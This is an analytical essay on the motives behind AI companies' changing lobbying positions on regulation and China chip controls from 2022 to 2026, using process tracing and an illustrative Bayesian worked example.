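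A company that really fears a Chinese lead should support measures that slow China even when they hurt the company. Chip controls are a fair test for Nvidia, whose main business is selling the chips. They are a weaker test for OpenAI and Anthropic, which buy chips and lose little if Chinese rivals can't have them. Both may gain, since chips that Nvidia can't sell in China are available to other customers. The harm to these two companies is mainly political.

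Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also says he wants America to lead, and concludes that Nvidia should be free to sell to China within limits set by national security. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he argues that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while a ban pushes China to build up rivals such as Huawei. Amodei replied in January 2026 that China will develop its own chip industry anyway, and that American chips only help it in the meantime. The Chinese government's conduct supports Amodei's view that sales won't keep China dependent. Nvidia disclosed in August that Beijing had restricted purchases of its H200 chips, even though Washington had licensed some of the sales. Huang may believe his argument, but his company would want to sell to China in any case, and he has valued that market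 at $50 billion.

The political risk arose because the Trump administration had become less strict about chips than its language on China suggested. By July 2025 it was approving sales of some Nvidia chips to China and considering whether to replace the Biden-era export rule at all (Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025)). Around the turn of 2026 it allowed sales of the more powerful H200. From then on, companies had reason to criticise the administration if they were worried about China and to keep quiet if they were trying to please it.

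OpenAI seems to have stopped pushing for strict limits on chip exports to China by October 2026. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report to that effect, based on accounts from congressional aides and lobbyists. "They got the message," one lobbyist said, adding that nobody wanted to challenge the president. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stay quiet. Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in the company in February, and in August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data centre that OpenAI will lease. OpenAI's public requests had softened too. In March 2025 it asked for "strict export controls" on China, but in June 2026 its request was a single line that did not name China.

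On 12 November, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had privately told lawmakers it supported tighter controls, and by the end of the month it was backing all three bills. In the meantime, the Democrats had won Congress, and a scandal over Huang's personal life had strengthened the case for controls among members of both parties. OpenAI had never publicly opposed the controls, and it may have been studying the bills, as Bloomberg's sources said. But its support was weakest when it would have annoyed the president and a major investor, and it returned after the politics changed.

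Anthropic passes the test more clearly. It publicly supported all three bills while the White House was approving sales, and in September 2026 it left a large trade association that was trying to soften the bills. It took these positions during its dispute with the Pentagon, when goodwill in Washington would have helped it.

Google cited a "global AI competition" when it asked for preemption in March 2025. Meta's use of the rivalry dates back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Yet when the White House considered sanctions and bans against Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2026, executives at Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia resisted, according to The Decoder. They argued, reasonably, that open models speed up innovation and cyber defence. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted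 restrictions, which would have hurt their competitors. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that these competitors' cheaper models were eroding the two companies' commercial edge. All six companies took the side that suited their business, so their positions on this question are weak evidence of who was sincere.

Microsoft perhaps has the most awkward record on China. In November 2026, The Information reported that Microsoft was close to a $500 million deal to let ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud (CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance*). OpenAI itself blocks most Chinese companies. Microsoft did not confirm the talks.

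### The case against the race argument

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, has written the most systematic critique of the idea that countries must give up safety oversight to win the race. He calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and examines its assumptions one by one, arguing that it fails even if national security is all that matters.

The first is that a burst of speed produces a durable lead. Abiri replies that AI spreads too quickly for a lead to last. Between late 2022 and late 2024, the price of running a model of a given ability fell by a factor of about 280. Many developers publish their models, and researchers take what they know to new employers. A country that gives up safety for speed therefore accepts lasting risks for a few months' advantage.

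Abiri disputes the second assumption, that oversight causes serious delay, by pointing to industries where it did not. The median review time for new medicines in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, and British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision raised more money than their peers. He accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive, as American banks found after the financial crisis.

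The third claim is that winning the race makes a country safer. Abiri thinks lightly regulated development makes it more vulnerable, first to cyberattacks and disinformation, later to biological weapons in the hands of small groups, and finally to systems that nobody controls. Each country's deregulation encourages the other's, and both end up less secure.

The best reply to Abiri begins with his own evidence. If leads last only a few months, a delay of a few months can decide who is ahead, so rapid diffusion makes leads less valuable but also makes delay more damaging. He grants that a short lead could be worth the sacrifice if it brought a decisive advantage. That might happen if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, because the leader could then extend its lead.

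His evidence on delay is also weaker than it looks. The medicines example compares slow regulation with faster regulation, not with no regulation. Ten months is also a very long time in an industry where developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says of the American companies. And the British firms that completed the tests may have been better to begin with.

A defender of the race argument can add that American rules do not bind Chinese developers. If a Chinese company gives away a model that can help design a pathogen, safeguards on American models offer limited protection. This is a good objection to relying only on rules for AI models, but some of the oversight Abiri wants to keep, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, works regardless of which model a criminal used.

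Abiri shows that the argument for lighter rules is much weaker than its supporters assume, at least for rules that cause little delay. He also says the argument persists because it serves powerful interests. Refuting the argument does not prove this, since executives can sincerely believe a bad argument.

### A reason or a justification?

The companies' belief in the rivalry can't by itself explain why they loosened their positions in 2024–25, because they already held it. Amodei held it in 2023, when he was asking for audits. A narrowing gap between American and Chinese models could explain a change, and the gap did narrow, but OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and asked for preemption before R1 appeared. In 2026 Chinese models were closer still in several areas, yet OpenAI moved towards binding rules, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it had loosened its position because China was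 catching up.

OpenAI seems to have cited China in its requests on domestic regulation mainly because the argument would appeal to its audience. Lehane may well have believed the argument, but OpenAI would probably have made much the same requests without it. Google's case is similar, since it had opposed a new AI regulator in 2023. Competition with China looks more like a real reason for Anthropic's position on chips, which the company held when doing so hurt it politically, but it did not lead Anthropic to ask for lighter rules at home.

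The race with China may also have influenced the companies indirectly. Cruz and Vance used it to argue against regulation, and Trump's officials built their AI policy around it. If Washington rejected strict rules for this reason, that changed which policies companies could hope to get and what they could gain by accepting regulation, regardless of what their executives thought about Chinese models.

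## What each explanation predicts and how to weigh evidence of motive

In early 2025 all four causes pushed most of the frontier companies in the same direction. Trump had just revoked Biden's executive order, OpenAI was raising up to $40 billion, and DeepSeek had released R1. State legislatures were considering hundreds of AI bills, which gave even sincere supporters of regulation some reason to worry about how regulation would turn out. We can't tell which cause was behind OpenAI's request for voluntary testing that March from the request alone, because we would expect it under any of the four.

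Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same observations, so more evidence of the same kind doesn't help us choose between them. For example, a company trying to please the White House in 2025 would have talked about beating China, and so would a company that was afraid of Chinese models. We can't tell these motives apart by collecting more speeches about China.

Overdetermination occurs when more than one cause was enough to produce the outcome without the others, as when a storm cuts the power line to a house whose owner has also stopped paying the bill. Observational equivalence limits what outsiders can learn, so a candid internal memo might remove it, but overdetermination is a fact about the events themselves. If OpenAI would have asked for voluntary rules for financial reasons alone, and also for political reasons alone, someone who read every company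 email would learn only that both causes were present.

### Where the predictions differ

The four explanations agree about early 2025, but they don't agree about every year, company and rule.

| Explanation | When the change comes | Which companies change most | Which rules they back | What they say in private | What would reverse the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated beliefs | After new evidence about the danger or about how rules work | Those with the most direct experience of that evidence | Rules aimed at the risks they have found, even expensive ones | The same as in public | Evidence pointing the other way |
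| Commercial | When funding, contracts or rivals raise or lower the cost of a rule | Those that most need capital or have the closest rivals | Rules that cost them little or cost rivals more | Cost, delay and market share | A change in finances, customers or competition |
| Accommodation | When power changes hands, or when they expect it to | Those that need most from the government | Whatever the people in power favour | What officials want and could take away | Another change of power, or less need for favours |
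| China race | When the gap with China narrows | All American developers, to a similar degree | Light rules at home, strict controls on chips | Estimates of Chinese progress | A wider American lead |

The column on timing is useful because a cause that stays the same can't by itself explain a change. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, give an example from Chile, where the right-wing opposition accepted the abolition of a tax subsidy for the rich in 2005. One explanation was that Chile's political institutions encourage consensus. But members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that the right had blocked the same measure several times before, under the same institutions. Fairfield and Charman judged this testimony about 1,000 times more probable if a public appeal to equality during the 2005 election campaign had forced the right to give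 way than if consensual institutions had led it to accept the reform. They judged it only about twice as probable under the public-appeal explanation as under a third explanation, that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose from the reform by 2005.

Likewise, all the AI companies wanted to make money in 2023, so the commercial explanation needs evidence that something about their finances or competitors changed before their positions did.

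The hardest explanations to tell apart are accommodation and the version of updated beliefs in which a company changes its mind about what can pass. Under both, a company's requests follow the mood in Washington. A company that only doubts whether a strict rule can pass has no reason to call the rule harmful, as Altman did in May 2025. A company that wants favours has a reason to, but so does one that sincerely believes the rule is harmful.

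### Public positions and real preferences

Most of the table depends on knowing what a company wants, and its public positions are an unreliable guide. Hacker and Pierson (2002) call this the problem of preferences in *Business Power and Social Policy*, their study of how much influence employers had over the early American welfare state. Companies anticipate how others will react, so they may support the best outcome they think they can get instead of the one they want. An outsider has to work out whether a company's support reflects a genuine preference or "reluctant acquiescence".

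Suppose a company prefers no law to a transparency law, and a transparency law to a licensing law. If legislators are choosing between no law and a transparency law, the company will oppose the transparency law. If the choice becomes one between transparency and licensing, the company will support the transparency law, even though its preferences haven't changed.

Support for a law that already exists is harder still to interpret. Hacker and Pierson point out that businesses may come to support a law because they can't repeal it, because they have softened it, or because they have changed their minds. OpenAI's support in 2026 for SB 53, which it already had to obey, could have any of these causes.

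The history of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, shows how misleading the public record can be. Business groups and the American Medical Association opposed the programme, and in 1960 they backed a much smaller scheme to try to prevent it. After the Democrats' 1964 landslide made some version of Medicare almost certain, the medical association promoted its own limited alternative, and a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers said industry could strongly support a voluntary insurance plan drafted by a Republican. Broockman (2012), in *The “Problem of Preferences”*, uses archives and recorded telephone calls to argue that none of these groups wanted the programme. Their tactic backfired when the chairman of the House committee combined their alternatives with the administration's bill to produce a much larger law.

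Broockman proposes comparing what an organisation says at different times and to different audiences. If a company supports a moderate law only when a stricter one is about to pass, and loses interest once the stricter one becomes unlikely, its support was probably tactical. Private statements help, though they aren't conclusive. The political scientist Peter Swenson, who thinks many employers really did want a welfare state, relies partly on what they said in private letters and meetings. But a company talking privately to a senator is still lobbying, and it may exaggerate its opposition, in private as well as in public, to win concessions on a bill it could accept. The best private evidence is probably a document that the company wrote for its own use and never expected an official to read.

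### Costly signals

Actions can be better evidence of motive than statements if they are so costly that someone with a different motive would be unlikely to imitate them. Such actions are called costly signals. The idea has been influential in the study of war, where a government that is willing to fight needs to distinguish itself from one that is bluffing. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes two ways to do this, both from the political scientist James Fearon. A government can sink costs, which means taking on costs it can't recover, or it can tie its hands, which costs nothing unless it later backs down. In 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied both ideas to AI. Its examples include public commitments to test models (tying hands) and licensing and registration requirements (sunk costs).

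A company gives up very little by asking for legislation until a legislature acts on it. The request might make it harder to oppose such a bill later, since doing so would be embarrassing, but the penalty for backing down seems to be low. Altman endorsed licensing in 2023 and rejected prior approval in 2025 without any obvious damage to OpenAI's funding or its access to officials.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it implies. A public letter supporting a bill is easy to fake because the company's lobbyists can still work against the bill. A donation is harder to fake because the company has to give up the money.

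An expensive action is evidence of a company's motive only if a company with a different motive wouldn't have taken it. Suppose that delaying a model costs a company $50 million and improves its reputation by an amount worth $30 million. A company interested only in profit would lose $20 million by delaying, so it would refuse. A company that also valued the added safety at $40 million would go ahead. But if the better reputation were worth $60 million, perhaps because the company was about to sell shares, both would delay, and we would learn nothing about their motives. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would therefore have been stronger evidence of its motive in a year when it wasn't preparing to go public.

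A costly signal may also rule out one motive without identifying the right one. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is good evidence that it was not simply trying to please the administration, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic acted on principle or expected customers to admire a company that did.

### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Political scientists use process tracing to explain single events. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that helps tell one explanation from another. The paper describes four tests, which Stephen Van Evera devised and Andrew Bennett developed. They differ in whether an explanation must pass to survive, and in whether passing is enough to establish it.

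Straw-in-the-wind evidence makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible. For example, OpenAI quoted Trump's executive order in its March 2025 submission, which fits accommodation only a little better than the other explanations. Several such pieces of evidence can add up to a good case if they don't all result from the same fact. If one speechwriter put the administration's vocabulary into ten documents, we learn about as much from all ten as from the first.

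An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain in contention, but passing doesn't prove it. For example, if DeepSeek's R1 caused OpenAI to ask for preemption, OpenAI must have asked after R1 appeared. OpenAI had already asked in the *Economic Blueprint*, before R1 appeared, so the claim fails. This rules out only that claim, and OpenAI could still have been worried about China for other reasons.

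Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation, but the lack of it doesn't refute the explanation. A smoking gun for accommodation would be an internal OpenAI memo from early 2025 that recommended dropping compulsory tests so that officials would approve data centres faster. No such memo is public, but that is only weak evidence against accommodation, because executives could have reached the same decision in a conversation.

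A doubly decisive test would confirm one explanation and eliminate the others. Suppose a company had prepared two policy plans in October 2024, one for each possible winner of the presidential election, and had asked for compulsory testing only in the plan for a Democratic victory. The company's finances, its rivals and the threat from China would have been the same in both plans, so none of them could explain the difference. To settle the matter, the plans would also have to give the company's reason, because it might have thought compulsory testing was a good idea that could not pass under Trump. Collier cites Bennett's view that single tests this strong are rare in social science, and that researchers usually have to combine several weaker ones.

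Combining tests often means eliminating explanations one by one, which works only if the list is complete. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which the killer is a horse rather than any of the human suspects. The four explanations here may also omit a cause, such as a change in who writes a company's policy.

The same fact can serve as a different test depending on how we word the explanation. If accommodation means that every company gives way under enough pressure, Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is a hoop test, and the explanation fails it. If it means only that companies tend to give way, the same conduct is a straw in the wind. Fairfield and Charman would drop the test categories entirely, because they think evidence differs only in strength. They point out that one published example of a smoking gun was just four times as probable under the favoured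 explanation as under its alternative.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change our confidence in an explanation:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) is the probability we gave explanation H before considering the evidence E. P(E | H), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if H were true. To find P(E), we multiply P(H) by the likelihood for each explanation and add the results. Dividing each product by P(E) gives that explanation's new probability and makes the new probabilities sum to 100 per cent. The likelihood ratio, which is the likelihood under one explanation divided by the likelihood under another, shows how strongly the evidence favours the first over the second.

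The example concerns OpenAI, and all the numbers are illustrative. Each explanation starts at 25 per cent, one of the options Fairfield and Charman recommend when there is no agreed reason to favour any of them. The first piece of evidence is OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 before the 2024 election. The commercial explanation gets the highest likelihood, 0.7, because the bill threatened developers with liability. Updated beliefs and the China race get 0.3 each, since either could have led OpenAI to oppose the bill but neither required it. Accommodation gets 0.15, because a Democrat was still president. Multiplying the commercial explanation's starting probability by its likelihood gives 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175. The products for all four explanations add up to 0.3625, so the probability of the commercial explanation rises to 0.175 / 0.3625, or about 48 per cent.

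The second piece of evidence is OpenAI's call for mandatory federal rules in September 2026. The updated-beliefs explanation gets 0.6, because models had become much more capable. The commercial explanation gets 0.3, because a company may sometimes want rules that bind its rivals. Accommodation gets 0.1, because the White House still preferred voluntary measures. The China race also gets 0.1, because Chinese developers had come closer.

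| Explanation | Start | Likelihood of opposing SB 1047 | Result | Likelihood of the 2026 call | Result | Result if accommodation's last likelihood is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated beliefs | 25% | 0.3 | 21% | 0.6 | 41% | 38% |
| Commercial | 25% | 0.7 | 48% | 0.3 | 48% | 44% |
| Accommodation | 25% | 0.15 | 10% | 0.1 | 3% | 13% |
| China race | 25% | 0.3 | 21% | 0.1 | 7% | 6% |

(Some columns do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.)

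The last column assumes that OpenAI expected the Democrats to gain power and wanted to please them early. This assumption raises the likelihood of the call for binding rules under accommodation from 0.1 to 0.4, and so raises accommodation's final probability from 3 to 13 per cent, although the evidence is the same. Anyone who makes this adjustment after seeing the election result should be suspicious of it, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a company must have known who would win.

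The commercial explanation's lead over updated beliefs, 48 to 41, is too small to mean anything. Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels. A likelihood ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, a ratio of 100 is 20 decibels, and about 30 decibels counts as decisive. They cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that one decibel is the smallest difference in belief that people can reliably judge. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the commercial explanation over updated beliefs by about 0.7 decibels, which is below that threshold. They favour it over accommodation by about 11 decibels, or by 5 after the adjustment.

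Different starting probabilities can also change how the explanations rank. Someone who began with 40 per cent on updated beliefs and 20 per cent on each of the other three would finish with 59 per cent on updated beliefs and 34 per cent on the commercial explanation.

### What the percentages hide

Both sets of likelihoods are judgements. Fairfield and Charman warn that numbers can give vague opinions false precision, and they don't recommend working through a whole case this way. Their analysis of six pieces of evidence about Chile ran to more pages than the article it tested. The numbers are more useful for locating a disagreement. Two people who reach different conclusions about OpenAI can check whether they started from different probabilities or disagree about how a profit-seeking company would have behaved in September 2026.

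Pieces of evidence can also be connected, so the likelihood of the 2026 call should take into account that OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. If we think a profit-seeking company that had fought one binding law was unlikely to ask for another, we might halve the likelihood of the call under the commercial explanation to 0.15. The probability of the updated-beliefs explanation would then be 55 per cent, and that of the commercial explanation 32 per cent.

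A company's statements about its motives need similar care. Lehane attributes OpenAI's new positions to a jump in capabilities, but his saying so doesn't establish that it's true. An executive with a commercial motive would probably have said the same thing, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

A more basic problem is that Bayes' rule in this form assumes that exactly one explanation is true, when OpenAI could easily have had several motives. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating mixtures as separate hypotheses, such as "mostly money, with some politics". But four causes can combine in 15 ways if at least one is present, even before we ask how much each contributed, and few people could say how probable OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 would be under each combination. The 48 per cent in the table is the probability that the commercial explanation is the correct one, not the share of OpenAI's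 motivation that came from money.

It may be better to ask which causes made a difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company stops supporting licensing once the pressure on it reaches 10. Money contributes 6, politics 5, China 2 and new beliefs 1, for a total of 14. The total would be 8 without money and 9 without politics, so the company would have kept its position in either case. Without China the total would be 12, and the company would still have changed its position. Money and politics therefore each made a difference and China didn't, although an honest executive could name all four as reasons.

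This test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If money and politics were two such causes, taking away either would change nothing, and we would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. We can address this by asking about a specific part of the change in position instead of the whole. Trump's victory can't have created OpenAI's wish for relief from state rules, for example, but OpenAI might not have asked for federal testing to be voluntary if he had lost.

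## Did the change begin before the 2024 election?

Trump's return to power can't have started the companies' resistance to binding rules, because they were already resisting such rules under Biden. OpenAI asked European legislators to soften a binding law in 2022, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 in the summer of 2024. The new administration may still have changed how much the companies asked for, and how openly they asked.

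### OpenAI's requests to the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements, including traceability and human oversight, for systems it classes as "high-risk". In 2022 legislators were debating whether to include general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, because customers could use them in risky ways. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels and, according to the officials' record, expressed concern that the law would treat more systems as high-risk by default. In September OpenAI sent the officials a seven-page white paper.

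OpenAI's most important request was to change an exemption. Under the draft, a developer could avoid the high-risk duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its instructions, but not if it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would encourage developers to "turn a blind eye", because those that looked for misuse would lose the exemption. It asked legislators to exempt any developer that forbade high-risk uses, periodically assessed the potential for misuse and took reasonable measures against it. The objection is sound, but the change would have freed OpenAI from the duties in return for precautions it said it was already taking.

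OpenAI also asked legislators to drop a clause that would have classified a system as high-risk if its text could pass for a person's, and to rely on labelling duties instead. It wanted permission to update models for safety reasons without a new official assessment each time, provided it withdrew any update that later seemed harmful. It also wanted to keep the drafting of job descriptions and exam questions out of the high-risk categories for employment and education.

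The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the clause on human-like text. It gave developers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, such as risk assessments and disclosures about copyrighted training data. It is unclear how much of this was OpenAI's doing, because Microsoft, Google and the Biden administration had also lobbied for lighter duties. American officials warned in October 2022 that risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

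Perrigo contrasts the lobbying with Altman's public calls for regulation. The contrast is fair, but the timing weakens it. OpenAI sent the White Paper eight months before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and the paper mostly concerned GPT-3, which was probably well below the threshold he had in mind for a licence. The two positions were closest in time in May 2023, when Altman testified to the Senate and also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew that warning.

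Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained to TIME that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but opposed legislators' proposal to make them a legal minimum. His criticism fits the White Paper well but not the Senate testimony, in which Altman asked for compulsory tests much like OpenAI's own. OpenAI seems to have been more willing to accept binding rules from an agency that did not exist than from a law that legislators were about to pass.

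### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 is a better test than the AI Act because it was an American bill aimed at the most expensive models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of over $10 million.

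Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down completely, and publish a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". The bill defined this as one of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
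- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity.

Starting in 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, according to Inside Global Tech.

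Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued developers and asked a court to stop a violation before anyone was harmed. After a catastrophe, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol in deciding whether the developer was liable, even if a customer or a criminal had misused the model. Developers would not have needed a licence. They would have judged the risk themselves and answered for that judgement in court, whereas under Altman's 2023 proposal an official could have refused permission. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz described the required safeguards as mostly a matter of having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

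Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The March 2024 text required a "positive safety determination" before training began. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would also have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual certifications. Legislators removed the division from the bill in August.

### The companies' letters

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the March version partly because they thought the federal government was already dealing with the issue (CalChamber, 2024). In August the Chamber wrote that the amendments had not addressed most of its core concerns (CalChamber, 2024). Its main objection was that developers would be liable for what other people built with their models. It expected this liability to stop the release of large open models.

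Meta, which releases many of its models openly, had made the same objection in June. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI and would make developers liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). In a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, he also wrote that no benchmarks existed for the tests the bill called for. A company can't control a model after releasing it openly, so Sherman's first objection may have been both sincere and good for Meta's business.

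Google and Microsoft also sent lawmakers lengthy letters, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported. Their opposition to SB 1047 was consistent with their earlier argument in Europe that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a risky use, not on those that build general-purpose systems. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* gives a simpler commercial reason for opposing the bill, that it targeted large companies rather than start-ups.

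In July, in the first of two letters, Anthropic (2024) said it would not support the bill as it stood. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to penalise a developer for an inadequate protocol before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and Anthropic had found many ambiguities when it first tried to apply it. Anthropic wanted the state to check only that developers published a protocol and were truthful about it, and to intervene further only if a catastrophe was imminent. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor protocol had contributed to it. Anthropic also asked legislators to abolish the Frontier Model Division and to extend the 72-hour deadline to 15 days.

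They agreed to some of this. The division was gone and pre-harm enforcement was much narrower, but the deadline had not moved. On 21 August Amodei told Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain (Anthropic (2024)). A critic could fairly say that Anthropic had helped to weaken the bill and then only half endorsed it. But Anthropic accepted liability for misuse by others, which Meta and the business groups disliked most. A company that only wanted to avoid costs would probably have fought that too.

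Amodei also forecast in the letter that more prescriptive rules, of the kind that work in aerospace, might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years". In June 2026, 22 months later, he asked for compulsory testing modeled on aviation. That forecast is better evidence for the updated-beliefs explanation than anything he wrote in 2026, because he could not have written it to justify the later request.

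OpenAI's letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, has the same date as Amodei's. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that Washington should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competitiveness (OpenAI (2024)). He also wrote that state agencies would compete with federal ones for scarce experts and that engineers might leave California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024)). Wiener was nearly right, since Kwon mentions the safety protocols and the attorney general's powers but objects to who would enforce the duties rather than to the duties themselves. Amodei agreed that the federal government might, in theory, be the best place to handle these risks, but he backed a state law because he doubted that Congress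 would act in time.

Musk wrote on X a few days later that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill, since governments regulate other products that could endanger the public.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported his warning that it could give people a "false sense of security" because it targeted only large and expensive models. According to The Decoder, he also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His reasoning resembles what Google and Microsoft had told the EU.

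### Did OpenAI want federal rules?

Kwon ended the letter by noting that the federal government primarily regulates the telephone and the internet, and wrote that AI "needs to be regulated in the same way". If OpenAI opposed SB 1047 only because it was a state law, it should have asked for similar duties in federal law when federal officials invited proposals early in 2025. OpenAI replied in March, less than seven months after Kwon's letter.

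OpenAI asked for a voluntary partnership and relief from state laws, but not for the federal rules that were supposed to replace those laws. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, observed that the proposed framework "would not set rules". He also noted that the administration's mass firings had already gutted the AI Safety Institute, which OpenAI had suggested might run the framework.

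Kwon hardly asked for binding federal rules in August 2024, even though a Democrat was president. This weakens the defense that OpenAI didn't ask for them in March 2025 because they had no chance. His 2024 letter named three federal bills that OpenAI supported, which would give congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources, and pay for AI education. He offered the first as an example of a bill "to regulate frontier AI models", but he described no duty it would impose on developers. He also praised the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House. He never ruled out compulsory federal rules, so the letter doesn't prove that OpenAI had abandoned them. But it suggests that OpenAI preferred federal regulation partly as a way to resist the one binding law that was close to passing.

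### Before and after November 2024

| Subject | Before the election | Early 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties on general-purpose models | OpenAI resists them in the EU; OpenAI, Google and Meta oppose SB 1047 | The same three want relief from state rules | Began earlier |
| Federal or state rules | OpenAI asks California to leave frontier models to Washington | OpenAI and Google ask Washington to override the states | Grew stronger |
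| China | One mention in Kwon's letter | A reason for every group of OpenAI's requests | Grew stronger |
| Testing | Altman wants it compulsory (2023); Kwon praises voluntary commitments (2024) | OpenAI wants it "purely voluntary" | Hinted at earlier, explicit in 2025 |
| Preemption without an equivalent federal standard | Absent from Kwon's letter | In OpenAI's submission | New |
| Rewards for volunteering | Absent from Kwon's letter | Easier federal contracts, protection from liability | New |
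| Vocabulary | Safety, international declarations, Biden's "landmark" order | Freedom, dominance, Trump's order | New |

The change of vocabulary is the clearest effect of the new government, but it reveals little about what a company wants.

The request for preemption is more important, but Kwon's silence about it in 2024 is only weak evidence that OpenAI began to want it after Trump won. The White House did not invite comments until February 2025, so OpenAI may have wanted preemption earlier but not been asked. Kwon did have an opportunity to request it in his 2024 letter, which listed the federal measures OpenAI supported and complained about a "patchwork of state laws" that a federal override would have solved. But he was writing to a state senator, and it would have been tactless to ask for an override there.

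### Too many events in four months

The revocation of Biden's order, the release of R1, OpenAI's fundraising and the many new state bills all fell between the election and OpenAI's submission, so none of them can explain the White Paper or the letters on SB 1047, which came earlier. The revocation and R1 also came too late to prompt OpenAI's request for preemption, which was already in the *Economic Blueprint*, although OpenAI could easily have guessed that Trump would revoke the order. The revocation also left a gap in federal law, which would have given a company that sincerely wanted federal rules more reason to ask for them.

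The effect of OpenAI's need for capital is harder to separate from the effect of politics, because that need was growing both before and after the election. State bills also increased at the same time as the government changed. The dates cannot show whether OpenAI would have asked for preemption in January 2025 under a President Harris, with the same investors and the same bills. If it would have, accommodation explains only the wording of its request.

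### Did the companies see Trump coming?

Kwon wrote his letter opposing SB 1047 eleven weeks before the election. OpenAI may already have expected Trump to win and begun adapting to him, in which case its opposition to the bill would be evidence for the accommodation explanation.

This can't explain the White Paper, which OpenAI sent before Trump had announced that he was running. It is also a doubtful explanation for August 2024. By then Kamala Harris had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, and polls and betting markets showed a close race. Suppose, as before, that a company looks three years ahead and cares equally about every month. With five months of Biden's term left and even odds, it would have expected about 20 months under a Democratic president and 16 under Trump. Trump's chances would have had to reach about 58 per cent before the company had reason to prefer him. Betting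 markets did put them higher than that for part of July, before Biden withdrew, so the objection has some basis, but OpenAI would have had to decide in those weeks and not reconsider after Harris replaced Biden.

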